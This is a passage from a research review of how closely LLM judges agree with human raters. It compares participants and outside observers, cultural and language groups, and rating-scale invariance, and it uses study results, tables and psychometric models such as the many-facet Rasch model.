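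Gemini's apparent parity with the experts is slightly overstated, because its ratings were compared with the median of three experts' ratings rather than with one expert's. If we treat the kappas as correlations, we would expect a fourth expert to reach about 0.68 against that median, compared with Gemini's 0.60. Gemini's prompt also explained the researchers' view of empathic communication and gave three examples with expert scores. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can apply these experts' standard when the prompt provides it, though somewhat less reliably than another expert would.

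Kumar and colleagues stress that they studied only strangers and that their results may not carry over to longer or more intense relationships. Strangers have no shared history that a transcript could leave out. In one of the four datasets, the partner with the problem wasn't human, so there were no private feelings to misread.

### Ratings from the people who took part

In another of the four datasets, the people who had shared their problems also rated how the replies made them feel. On the six questions with such ratings, the median kappa with these participants was 0.33 for crowd workers but only 0.11 for experts. Kumar and colleagues suspect that participants and crowd workers both inflated their ratings to be polite, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

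They made this comparison for experts and crowd workers, not for the models. One can't infer Gemini's result from its agreement with the experts. If a judge has a correlation of $r_{JE}$ with experts and the experts have a correlation of $r_{EP}$ with participants, the judge's correlation with participants can lie anywhere in the range

$$r_{JE}\,r_{EP} \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_{JE}^2)(1 - r_{EP}^2)}$$

With values of 0.60 and 0.11, that range is −0.73 to 0.86. A judge that passes a test against experts could therefore be good or very bad at predicting how the recipient felt.

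In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) tested judges against participants' own accounts of 1,636 recorded conversations. The participants were strangers who had agreed to talk for at least 25 minutes and then answered a survey about how it went. The researchers turned the answers into a success score for each conversation. Four open models, none larger than about 30 billion parameters, rated the conversations from recordings or transcripts. The highest rank correlation with the survey-based scores was 0.32 from a recording and 0.28 from a transcript.

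The judges could tell extreme cases apart. When the researchers paired each of the 91 most successful conversations with each of the 35 least successful, the best judge scored the more successful one higher 94% of the time. But choosing the longer transcript worked 83% of the time. On pairs drawn from the whole range, where participants had scored one conversation clearly higher than the other, the best judge was right 66% of the time and the length rule 61%. Larger models might do better. Judges that were given the speakers' voices did not do consistently better, so the missing tone of voice probably doesn't explain the poor results, at least for these models.

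Züfle and colleagues had no outside people rate these conversations, so we can't tell whether the judges missed something a human listener would have caught. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for social media posts. In the study, 123 people in the United States submitted a total of 729 of their own posts and marked which of 28 emotion categories each one expressed. Six other people and five language models then labelled each post.

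| Who labelled the post | Share of labels that were correct | Share of the author's emotions found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| People of the author's age group, gender and race | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People who differed on at least two of these | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

All the figures are averages across the categories. The models did better than people overall because they found more of the emotions, not because their labels were more often right. People similar to the authors matched or beat the models on grief, sadness and curiosity. Even the models missed half of what the authors reported, although the question was about emotions expressed in the post, which should be easier to see than ones the author kept private. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) describes similar mismatches in customer-service chats, where some customers reported annoyance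 in messages that outsiders read as neutral.

Human observers, like models, therefore have low agreement with participants. A company that replaces its outside raters with an LLM judge may lose little accuracy about how users feel, because those raters were not very accurate either.

### The same problem between friends and between lovers

Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, came closest to varying intimacy alone. They built 156 everyday scenarios, such as a failed exam or a quarrel about late-night gaming, and wrote one version of each for friends and one for a couple. Both versions have the same problem and goal but differ in tone and forms of address. Language models played both sides of each conversation. Afterwards, the model that had raised the problem rated its partner on four qualities, including whether it felt understood. Two outside judges, Claude Sonnet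 4.6 and GPT-5, scored the transcripts on other qualities.

The participants gave friends higher ratings than romantic partners, while the outside judges did the reverse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges focus on the observable quality of a reply, while participants also bring expectations about the relationship. The participants were language models, with no shared past and no private feelings beyond what the researchers had written into their prompts. Their disagreement with the judges shows that a model's ratings can depend on the role it plays, but it doesn't show how a real couple would have felt or whether closeness misleads an outsider.

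The reversal also depends on which quality the judges rate. In the emotional support scenarios, they scored Gemini 2.5 Pro higher for support as a romantic partner (4.5 and 4.8 out of 5) than as a friend (4.1 and 4.6). For practical solutions, they scored it higher as a friend (2.3 and 2.8, compared with 2.0 and 2.5). Participants in these scenarios were about equally satisfied with Gemini as a romantic partner (3.9) and as a friend (4.0). When the researchers told a DeepSeek model to be emotionally distant, participants and judges both generally rated it lower as a romantic partner.

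The two judges almost agreed on how six models ranked as companions, differing only on the order of fourth and fifth place. Their rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.971, where 1 means identical rankings. Four people who rated 192 of the conversations had a W of 0.579. Because W depends on the number of raters, average rank correlations are easier to compare. These were 0.94 between the judges and 0.44 between pairs of people. The people's combined ranking had a correlation of only 0.545 with the judges', though six models are too few to measure this well.

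Two graduate students also chatted with the models and rated the conversations. Their average rating was 2.8 for the ordinary DeepSeek model and 3.0 for a version told to fear closeness. The simulated participants had rated the ordinary version much higher than the fearful one, 3.9 to 2.8. With only four student conversations per version, this is only weak evidence, but it is a reason to test simulated participants before using them in place of real ones.

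### Correct advice that people didn't want

A judge can also miss what people want even when the relevant evidence is in the text. *EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) had language models write short Japanese dialogues between a patient with a chronic illness and a supporter. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100 dialogues from each model on seven criteria, including empathy, harmlessness and how secure the reply would make the patient feel. Three crowd workers rated each dialogue on the same criteria.

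The judge gave OpenAI's o3-pro full marks for general empathy on every dialogue and gave a DeepSeek model an average of 4.25 out of 5. People rated the two almost equally, at 4.03 and 4.04. They also gave DeepSeek slightly higher scores for harmlessness and the patient's sense of security, while the judge gave o3-pro full marks on both.

The researchers then read the dialogues with the largest disagreements and asked Gemini to explain its scores. Its explanations emphasized politeness, accurate information and suitable advice, while people wanted the supporter to acknowledge the patient's pain before trying to fix anything. In one case, o3-pro pointed out the patient's mistake and added that it wasn't too late to correct it. The advice was constructive, but the researchers think it could put more pressure on somebody who was already struggling.

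On the four criteria where the judge's scores for o3-pro varied at all, they correlated with human ratings at between −0.04 and 0.16. The judge gave nearly every o3-pro dialogue top marks, so these low correlations overstate how much it disagreed with the human raters. For the other three models, the correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.79. The judge could thus tell a poor supporter from a decent one, but it couldn't distinguish among polished replies. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also a weaker model than o3-pro, and a stronger one might have found more faults.

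This disagreement is between two kinds of observer, since the raters were not patients. A patient might agree with the crowd workers, or might have welcomed the advice. Anyone reading the dialogue can see whether the supporter acknowledges the pain or goes straight to a solution, without knowing about the relationship. A rubric that asked about this directly might therefore fix much of the problem, as separate questions about advice and elaboration seem to have helped in Kumar and colleagues' study.

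### When the participant is the wrong person to ask

Participants know their own feelings best, but they may not notice everything a reply does. If a user complains about a colleague, a chatbot can comfort them while also agreeing that the colleague is a bully, even though it has heard only the user's side. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) call this "endorsement" and worry that it could strengthen a mistaken interpretation and prolong distress.

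Researchers collected about 9,000 GPT-5.6 replies to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. When told to act as a close friend, the model was more soothing than by default, but it also endorsed the user's account more and offered other views less. Telling it to act as a therapist also made it more soothing, but it endorsed the user's account less and offered other views more. Yet 94 members of the public who compared replies to the same posts found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, with average ratings of 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

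The raters also looked for the behaviors directly. A majority of lay raters caught only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two raters with clinical training had both identified. The endorsement scores of two LLM judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, agreed more closely with the clinically trained raters' average (weighted kappas of 0.63 and 0.65) than the lay raters' average did (0.41).

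This is a good argument against relying only on users' satisfaction, but it has limits. The clinically trained raters' agreement with each other on endorsement had a kappa of only 0.40, so their ratings are an unreliable standard. The lay raters were reading other people's posts, so despite the paper's title, the study didn't test whether users would see endorsement in replies to themselves. Chi and colleagues also didn't measure harm, and agreeing with someone's account can be right, especially if they were treated unfairly.

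People can also report their own feelings carelessly. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2025) used essays by people who had read distressing news stories and rated their own empathy. When a self-rating in the training data differed greatly from a language model's rating of the essay, the researchers replaced it with the model's. A smaller model trained on the revised data was better at predicting other writers' unaltered self-ratings, which suggests that some of the replaced ratings were noise. But researchers testing a judge can't clean the self-reports this way, because replacing the ratings that disagree with a language model would make almost any similar judge look accurate.

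The criterion should determine whose judgment is used as the standard. The person who received a reply should judge whether it comforted them, even if their answer is noisy. If the criterion is whether the reply endorsed an unsupported accusation, the standard should be a trained observer's judgment, since the participant's satisfaction is little evidence either way.

### Is intimacy the cause?

A judge does not seem to fail just because the subject is emotional or personal. Gemini came close to the experts on most questions about strangers' troubles. In Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues' *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), 198 people and 14 language models read descriptions of fictional colleagues and rated how much they would like to spend time with them. The models ranked the descriptions much as people did, but their ratings were more extreme. The test was easy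 because the researchers had written some characters to be warm and others to be aggressive or entitled, but it did ask for a personal judgment, and the text supplied all the evidence for it.

Judges can also fail on conversations that aren't intimate. Züfle and colleagues had people compare recorded calls in which a customer booked or changed a flight. A held-out rater agreed with the others 84% of the time on which agent handled the task better. A rule that picked the shorter call was right 65% of the time, and none of the judges beat it.

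Whether the transcript shows the relevant evidence is therefore a better guide to when a judge can stand in for participants than the subject of the conversation is. Similarly, Contreras found that judges tracked people better on guardedness than on deference. Visible evidence is not always enough, since the judge of the Japanese dialogues had it and still gave too much credit for correct advice. When the evidence is missing, human outsiders struggle too, so a judge's low agreement with participants may reflect the limits of a transcript more than a weakness of the model.

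No study appears to have varied intimacy between real people while holding the topic, length and criterion fixed, so we don't know whether a close relationship between speakers reduces an LLM judge's accuracy more than a human outsider's. A study could ask pairs of friends and pairs of strangers to discuss the same problems, have the person with the problem rate each reply, and have outside readers and LLM judges predict those ratings from the transcripts. If readers and judges lost the same amount of accuracy on the friends' conversations, the likely cause would be missing evidence, and adding the friends' history to the prompt should help. If the judges lost more, intimacy itself would be a reason for caution about using them.

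## Do LLM judges track human judgment equally well across cultures and languages?

A judge may also lack knowledge that everyone in a community shares. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) showed AI-written stories to people from the communities the stories were about. One reader in Mozambique objected that nobody there wears a hat to a medical appointment, because people consider it disrespectful.

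An LLM judge could miss this problem by misreading the Portuguese, which is a failure of language. It could read the story correctly but lack information about the local rule on hats, which is a failure of cultural knowledge. Or it could have that information and still score the story by the standards of a country without that rule.

Each problem calls for a different test. If the judge struggles with the language, it should do better when given the same story in English. If it lacks cultural knowledge, adding the rule about hats to the prompt should help. If two cultures have different standards, people within each culture should agree with one another, but the two groups should score the story differently even though both understand it. In that case, no extra fact can make a single score right for both groups, and somebody has to decide whose standard the judge should apply. No study appears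 to have run all of these tests on the same texts, but several come close to isolating one of the problems.

### Command of the language

The figure researchers cite most often comes from a 2025 study by Fu and Liu, who tested five judges in 25 languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports their average Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels) as about 0.3. This measures how consistent the judges' verdicts were, not how well they agreed with people. Consistency was lower for low-resource languages, which have little text or labelled data for training models. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of the field, neither multilingual training nor larger models directly improved consistency.

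*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested models' command of a language directly. Professional linguists wrote 100 sentences in each of 30 languages, half of them containing a grammatical error. For languages other than English, they chose points of grammar that English doesn't have. In one Finnish example, three of five models accepted the wrong ending on the word for "to Thailand".

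The best of more than 50 models had a Matthews correlation of only 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Half the sentences were correct, so that score means at most about 68% accuracy. The models mostly erred by accepting incorrect sentences, so an LLM judge of grammar may well be too lenient. But the test was deliberately hard. The researchers kept only sentences that at least two of five models had misjudged, then picked the hardest, so a judge should do better on ordinary text.

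The same researchers also ran a test in which the judges only had to read English. Models translated 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back, and three small judges scored how much of the original meaning had survived. On a sample of 300 results, the judges' average score correlated at 0.78 with the average score of three professional annotators. The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.80 in each of three groups of languages, from the best-resourced to the least. This consistency is what one would expect if language is the main obstacle in such tasks, but the test didn't measure how well the judges would have scored the translations themselves.

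LLM judges are still worse than human annotators at rating how natural a text sounds to native speakers. *MENLO* (2025) found this gap in judges without special training, using 81,014 human ratings it collected in 47 language varieties. Training two models on the ratings narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) helps separate language from culture by translating English questions and chatbot answers into five other languages with Google Translate. Six LLM judges then answered yes or no on criteria such as whether the chatbot refused, whether its answer was safe and whether it took account of cultural cues in the question. The study has no human labels, so the alphas below measure only how much the judges agreed with one another. They come from 56 questions about violence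 and other overt harms.

| Language | Refusal | Safety | Cultural sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| French | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Arabic | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Farsi | 0.89 | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| Hindi | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Telugu | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

Agreement about safety was lower in Hindi and Telugu. The judges may be worse at understanding those languages, but poor machine translation would have a similar effect. Agreement about cultural sensitivity was close to zero even in English, so language can't be the main reason it was low.

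A vague criterion is a more likely reason. In the explanations from one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers found that cultural sensitivity sometimes meant mentioning cultural cues and sometimes meant avoiding stereotypes. In addition, most answers in this set were refusals or standard disclaimers, and it is hard to say what would make a refusal culturally sensitive.

On another set of questions, which asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, the judges agreed least about safety, with alphas just below zero in every language. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of this advice unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give it, while the other judges called most of it safe. The judges agreed slightly more about cultural sensitivity, with alphas of 0.10 to 0.25.

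### Stories judged by five African communities

Ochieng and colleagues compared LLM judges with people who knew the culture each story depicted. Seven models wrote illustrated stories about living with diabetes, set among the Hausa of Nigeria, the Kikuyu and Luo of Kenya, the amaXhosa of South Africa and the Xichangana community of Mozambique. The Mozambican stories were in Portuguese and the others in English. After practising on 20 stories, 19 people each scored about 40 stories set in their own community, rating from 0 to 100 how well each story fitted the community's way of life.

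Five judges, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, scored the same text and pictures on the same scale. In the table, human agreement is the intraclass correlation for a single rater, and the ranges cover all five judges.

| Community | Raters | Human agreement | Judges' correlation with people | People's average score | Judges' average minus people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 6 | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 | 65.6 | −6 to +6 |
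| Hausa | 3 | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 | 57.4 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.64 | 76.2 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 | 24.5 | +36 to +45 |
| amaXhosa | 2 | 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 | 62.8 | −1 to +15 |

Luo raters agreed with each other as well as amaXhosa raters did, but the LLM judges tracked the Luo ratings closely and the amaXhosa ratings poorly. The judges' proficiency in English is unlikely to explain the gap, since both sets of stories were in English. Country doesn't explain such differences either, because the judges did much better on Luo stories than on Kikuyu stories, and both groups live in Kenya.

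Some of the gap comes from panel size. The average of six Luo raters has a reliability of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the average of two amaXhosa raters. Correcting for this noise raises the judges' correlations to between 0.86 and 0.93 for Luo, but only to between 0.30 and 0.46 for amaXhosa. Each correlation is also uncertain because there are 40 stories per community, so a result of 0.33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.6. The gap between the two communities is still clear, so human agreement alone would not have predicted how well the judges did.

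The amaXhosa result is less reliable than the Luo one because it rests on scores from two women in their late twenties. A larger panel might give different average scores, and the LLM judges might track those better. The result is therefore weak evidence that LLMs know less about amaXhosa life than about Luo life.

The raters' comments suggest that some of the trouble comes from missing knowledge. One story presented umxhentso, an amaXhosa dance, as something to eat. Sadza, a Zimbabwean food, appeared in stories about three communities outside Zimbabwe. The models that wrote the stories made these mistakes, but a judge that lacks the same knowledge can't catch them.

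Raters also criticised stories that had no mistakes but hardly any local detail. An amaXhosa participant called one "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". LLM judges may be bad at noticing such omissions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at recognising appropriate content than at noticing when something was missing.

Ochieng and colleagues gave their judges a list of things to look for, such as names, food and forms of address, but no examples from the communities. Adding examples would be a good test of how much of the problem comes from a lack of knowledge about those communities.

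### Right order, wrong level

Correlation doesn't show whether judges score too high overall, as they did on the Xichangana stories. The judges ordered the stories somewhat as people did, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51, but their average scores were 36 to 45 points higher. People gave the stories an average of 24.5, which on the study's scale means weak or generic use of the culture. The judges' averages were in the range for stories that fit the community well.

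If a health service published only stories that scored above 50, the LLM judges would approve the typical story. The Xichangana readers would reject practically every story, because their scores varied little from one story to the next (standard deviation 4.5).

The size of the error depends mostly on the human scores, because the judges' averages hardly changed between communities. GPT-5.5's average, calculated by adding its error to the human average, was between 60 and 63 in all five communities, while the human averages ranged from 24.5 to 76.2. GPT-5.5 therefore scored the Mozambican stories far too high and the Kikuyu stories 15 points too low.

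Each community had its own raters, so some of this difference may come from stricter raters in Mozambique and more generous ones among the Kikuyu. But the Mozambican raters did have specific complaints. Besides the hat, one pointed out that the stories used verb forms typical of Brazilian Portuguese. A judge fluent in Portuguese could still miss that this was the wrong variety for Mozambique.

*DIWALI* (Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar, 2025) also found that LLM judges were too generous about culture. The researchers had seven small models adapt American school maths problems for Indian readers. In one case, Billy, who sells DVDs on a Tuesday, became Rohan, who sells CDs on Diwali. The name and the festival are Indian, but they object that selling CDs has no meaningful connection to Diwali.

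Five raters from different parts of India gave the models average scores of 0.75 to 2.68 out of 5 for cultural relevance. Two LLM judges, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, gave higher averages of 2.7 to 3.6. Both judges are small and old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. They also scored the full set of problems, while the raters scored a sample of 50 per model. Still, the Xichangana results show that much newer judges can make the same kind of error.

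### When neither culture is wrong

Two groups sometimes understand an item equally well but rate it differently. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from such cases. Its example is convenience store food, which Americans associate with low quality and people in mainland China associate with fresh, reliable meals.

The test has 626 items, each with an image and a question to be answered with a rating from 1 to 5. An image generator made an American and a Chinese version of each subject, such as a celebratory meal, with similar lighting and composition. Three experts familiar with both cultures wrote the questions, aiming for ones that called for an evaluation rather than a fact and that people from the two cultures might answer differently. Five American and five mainland Chinese raters, who also knew both cultures well, answered the questions.

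Raters agreed with others in their own group, with alphas of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese, but the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.12. The groups agreed on high ratings for 227 items and low ratings for 39, which left 360 contested.

To check that the raters had understood the images, the researchers also asked them how Chinese or American each image was, and the two groups gave nearly the same answers. This rules out simple confusion about what the images showed. Some raters may still have lacked relevant knowledge, since someone can recognise a Chinese convenience store without knowing how good its food is. The researchers made this less likely by choosing raters who knew both cultures.

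Six LLM judges, three from American developers and three from Chinese ones, rated the same items. Their ratings differed from the American raters' by an average of 1.37 points and from the Chinese raters' by 1.03, so they were closer to the Chinese raters' overall, though this depended on the image.

| Images | Judges' average error against American raters | Judges' average error against Chinese raters |
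|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

Much of this happens because the judges rarely gave low ratings. Only 6% to 16% of their scores, depending on the model, were a 1 or a 2. Each group of people rated images from its own culture more generously than the other group did, so a judge that rarely gives low ratings will be closer to the Americans on American images and to the Chinese on Chinese images. The judges lean towards the Chinese raters overall because the two groups' ratings differed more on the Chinese images, by an average of 2.16 points compared with 1.38 on the American images.

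Lee and colleagues argue that the judges also favor one culture's norms, because the lean persisted when they tried to remove it. When told to answer as an American, five of the six judges still came closer to the Chinese raters on Chinese images. Showing the judges five rated examples made the lean slightly stronger, whichever group the ratings came from.

This argument is weakened because neither method got the judges to give low ratings often. On items that the American raters had scored 2 or below on average, judges told to answer as an American gave a 1 or a 2 at most 27% of the time, and the examples didn't make low ratings more common. Leniency could therefore account for much of the remaining lean, and a test with more items that the Chinese raters scored low would help show whether it does.

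The prompt's language and the model's origin made little difference. Switching between English and Chinese prompts changed correlations with human ratings by less than 0.06. On Chinese images, the American-made models' ratings also leaned towards those of the Chinese raters, only slightly less than the Chinese-made models' ratings did.

Combining the two groups' ratings would have hidden this. If American raters give an image a 2 and Chinese raters give it a 4, a judge that gives it a 3 matches the average but neither group. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately.

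### Does the amount of text predict the gap?

The amount of text available in a language is a convenient predictor because anyone can look it up before collecting ratings. It predicts a model's command of the language well. Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the quality of round-trip translation and the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Newer models have narrowed the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages, so an old result for a language may be too pessimistic.

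The amount of text in a language is a weaker predictor of how well judges handle culture. Portuguese is one of the ten best-resourced languages in Burkert and colleagues' benchmark, yet the Portuguese stories about Mozambique produced the largest errors of level in the African study. More Brazilian text might even make the problem worse, if models apply Brazilian usage to Mozambique. The amount of English text can't explain the difference between the Luo and amaXhosa results either, because both sets of stories were in English. The amount of text about a community might be a better predictor than the amount in a language, but none of these studies measured it.

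Agreement also depends on the criterion. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's safety labels for 3,000 chatbot answers in South Asian languages with those of 18 bilingual annotators. The average kappa across languages was 0.63, far better than the same model's result on the DICES-990 conversations in Bavaresco and colleagues' study.

The datasets differ in many ways, but two features of *IndicSafe* probably helped its judge agree with its annotators. The annotators followed detailed guidelines that mirrored the judge's prompt, and refusals, which are easy to spot, had their own label. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which tests attempts to persuade models to ignore their safeguards, similarly found that its judge agreed with native speakers more on whether an answer was safe than on a graded score. A judge can therefore agree fairly well with people outside English when both use the same explicit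 criterion.

Researchers often don't check whether LLM judges track human judgment equally well across languages. In the survey of multilingual judging, 23 of the 33 papers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but not always in one where the judge's reliability was in doubt. One dialogue judge was built for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared with human ratings only in English. Of the eight papers with no such comparison, three used judges in low-resource languages. None of the 33 covered an indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

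Checking each language separately is feasible, at least for governments. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a joint safety test in ten languages. AI safety institutes and other public bodies from several countries each had people review the chatbots' responses and the LLM judge's verdicts in their own languages. For cultural criteria, the raters also need to come from the right community, since a Portuguese speaker from Brazil might not have noticed the hat.

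## Do people and LLM judges use a rating scale in the same way?

LLM judges scored the Mozambican stories about 40 points higher than local readers did, so a 60 from a judge didn't mean the same as a 60 from a reader. Averaging the two kinds of score would make little sense.

Psychologists face the same problem when they give one questionnaire to different groups of people. The property they want is measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the standard definition, which William Meredith published in 1993:

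$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here $X$ is the score, $\xi$ is the underlying quality, $g$ is the group and $F$ is the distribution of scores. Sühr and colleagues discuss tests that LLMs take, so their groups are test-takers. For judging, $\xi$ is the quality of a text and $g$ is the kind of rater. Equally warm replies should get the same distribution of scores from people as from LLM judges.

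This standard is very demanding because it covers the whole distribution. A judge would violate it just by making fewer random errors than people do. Researchers therefore usually test weaker levels of invariance.

### What each level of invariance permits

The weaker levels treat the score on each criterion $i$ as a straight line plus noise:

$$X_i = a_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

The intercept $a_i$ is the expected score of a text with zero quality, and the loading $\lambda_i$ is how much the score rises for each extra unit of quality.

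| Level | What must be equal for people and judges | What you can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which criteria reflect which underlying quality | Patterns, such as whether warmth and empathy go together |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Differences between texts |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Averages and pass marks |

Suppose two replies have a warmth $\xi$ of 1 and 3, and people score replies as 1 + $\xi$, giving 2 and 4. A judge that scores them as 2 + $\xi$ gives 3 and 5, so the gap between the replies is right but the average is a point too high. Another judge uses 2 + 0.5$\xi$ and gives 2.5 and 3.5, which matches people's average but halves the gap. Both judges correlate perfectly with people, but neither can replace them where the pass mark is 4. The first would pass a reply with a warmth of 2, which people score 3, and the second would fail the reply that people score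 4.

To test the levels, researchers fit the model to both groups at once, force the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal, and check how much the fit worsens. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) accepts a level if the fit indices change by no more than 0.01. One of these indices is the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is a perfect fit.

Invariance often fails between groups of people too. *Invariance and item bias of the Mental Health Continuum Short-Form* tested a well-being questionnaire on South African first-year students. Invariance held at every level between men and women. Across speakers of Afrikaans, English, Sesotho and Setswana, forcing equal loadings lowered the CFI by only 0.004, but forcing equal intercepts lowered it by 0.013, which is over the limit. The questionnaire therefore measures much the same thing in each language group, but comparing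 the groups' average well-being is risky.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) uses this kind of result to argue that invariance tests reveal little about how well LLMs imitate people, since human populations often fail them too. This is a fair objection to treating a failed test as proof that LLMs are fundamentally unlike people, but it is weaker for judges, where the question is practical. Unequal intercepts will cause wrong decisions when a judge has to apply a pass mark, however common they are among people, though they may not matter if you only need a ranking on one criterion.

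The test is easier to interpret for LLM judges than for questionnaires. When people and judges score the same texts, a gap in their averages must come from the raters, because the quality of the texts is the same for both. A gap between Afrikaans and Setswana speakers' average scores on a well-being questionnaire could instead reflect a real difference in well-being.

### Factor analyses of people and models together

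No study appears to have run this test on human and LLM ratings of the same texts. The closest study, *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity* (Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues, 2025), used 1,000 drawings by visual artists, people without art training, an image generator given human ideas, and the same generator without those ideas. GPT-4o and 255 people rated the drawings for liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics and curiosity.

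A model with a single underlying factor, creativity, fitted the human and GPT-4o ratings moderately well, with a CFI of 0.92. Further tests rejected equal loadings, and rejected the next level of equivalence even more clearly. With tens of thousands of ratings, such tests would detect even trivial differences, so the average scores are better evidence. People rated the artists' drawings highest and the unguided generator's lowest, with the other two groups in between. GPT-4o rated all four groups higher than people did and clearly separated only the unguided generator's drawings from the rest, so subtracting a constant from its scores would not have reproduced the human pattern. These results come from one older model rating pictures, so they are weak evidence about how current judges rate text.

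Other studies test invariance on questionnaires that LLMs fill in. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted, and that their answers didn't separate into the five personality factors found in people. In *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), simulated men and women passed the test of equal loadings, but forcing equal intercepts lowered the CFI by 0.021. These results concern how models describe a person, which is a different task from scoring somebody else's text.

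### The many-facet Rasch model

For ratings of text, the evidence mostly comes from another method, the many-facet Rasch model. It puts texts, criteria and raters on one scale, so it can estimate how strict a single judge is. For text $n$, criterion $i$, rater $j$ and score $k$:

$$\log \frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - s_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that the rater gives a score of $k$ instead of the score just below it. Four terms determine it:

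- $\theta_n$ is the quality of the text. Better texts are more likely to get the higher score.
- $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the criterion. It may be harder to earn a 5 for originality than for grammar.
- $s_j$ is the rater's severity. A severe rater needs more quality before giving the higher score.
- $\tau_k$ is the threshold of the category, since the step from 4 to 5 may be harder than the step from 2 to 3.

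Suppose raters pass or fail each text, and the difficulty and threshold are both 0. The chance of a pass is then $1/(1 + e^{-(\theta_n - s_j)})$.

| Quality of the text | Rater with severity 0 | Rater with severity 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 23% |
| 1 | 73% | 45% |
| 2 | 88% | 69% |

Both raters rank the texts identically, but only one of them passes a text of quality 1 more than half the time.

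In invariance terms, severity shifts the intercept. The model assumes that every rater separates good texts from bad ones equally sharply, which is like assuming equal loadings. When the data don't fit, researchers in the Rasch tradition treat the misfit as information about the raters or the criteria, rather than adding terms to make the model fit. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fits the model separately to human and LLM ratings of summaries, and studies which summaries remain hard to judge after accounting for quality and severity.

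A constant severity is easy to correct. It does more damage when it varies between domains. Suppose a judge has a severity of 0 on practical advice and 1.2 on emotional support, and two chatbots always give answers of quality 1. If 80% of chatbot A's test is practical advice and 80% of chatbot B's is emotional support, their pass rates are

$$A: 0.8 \times 0.73 + 0.2 \times 0.45 = 0.67 \qquad B: 0.2 \times 0.73 + 0.8 \times 0.45 = 0.51$$

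The chatbots are equally good, but A seems far better. If both were given the same questions, their pass rates would be equal, but their developers would still wrongly conclude that both are much worse at support than at advice.

Even when A and B answer the same questions, this judge can rank them wrongly. Suppose half the questions ask for advice and half for support. A has a quality of 1 on advice and 2 on support, and B has the reverse. A rater with a severity of 0 in both domains would pass each 81% of the time, but this judge passes A 71% of the time and B 67%.

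The thresholds can also show that raters aren't using a scale as its designers intended. Suppose a scale offers "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", and quality, difficulty and severity cancel out for a given text. Raters choose the three answers 21%, 58% and 21% of the time if the thresholds are −1 and 1, but 42%, 16% and 42% of the time if the thresholds are reversed. When thresholds are out of order, "neutral" is never the most likely answer, whatever the text's quality, and the scale works more like a yes-or-no question.

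### Hate speech rated by nine models

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) is the most complete test of this kind on LLM ratings of text. It uses the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments. Each person answered ten questions about each comment they rated, ranging from its general sentiment, through insult and humiliation, to whether it calls for violence or mass killing. The corpus's creators designed the questions with the Rasch model in mind, as steps along a single scale of hatefulness.

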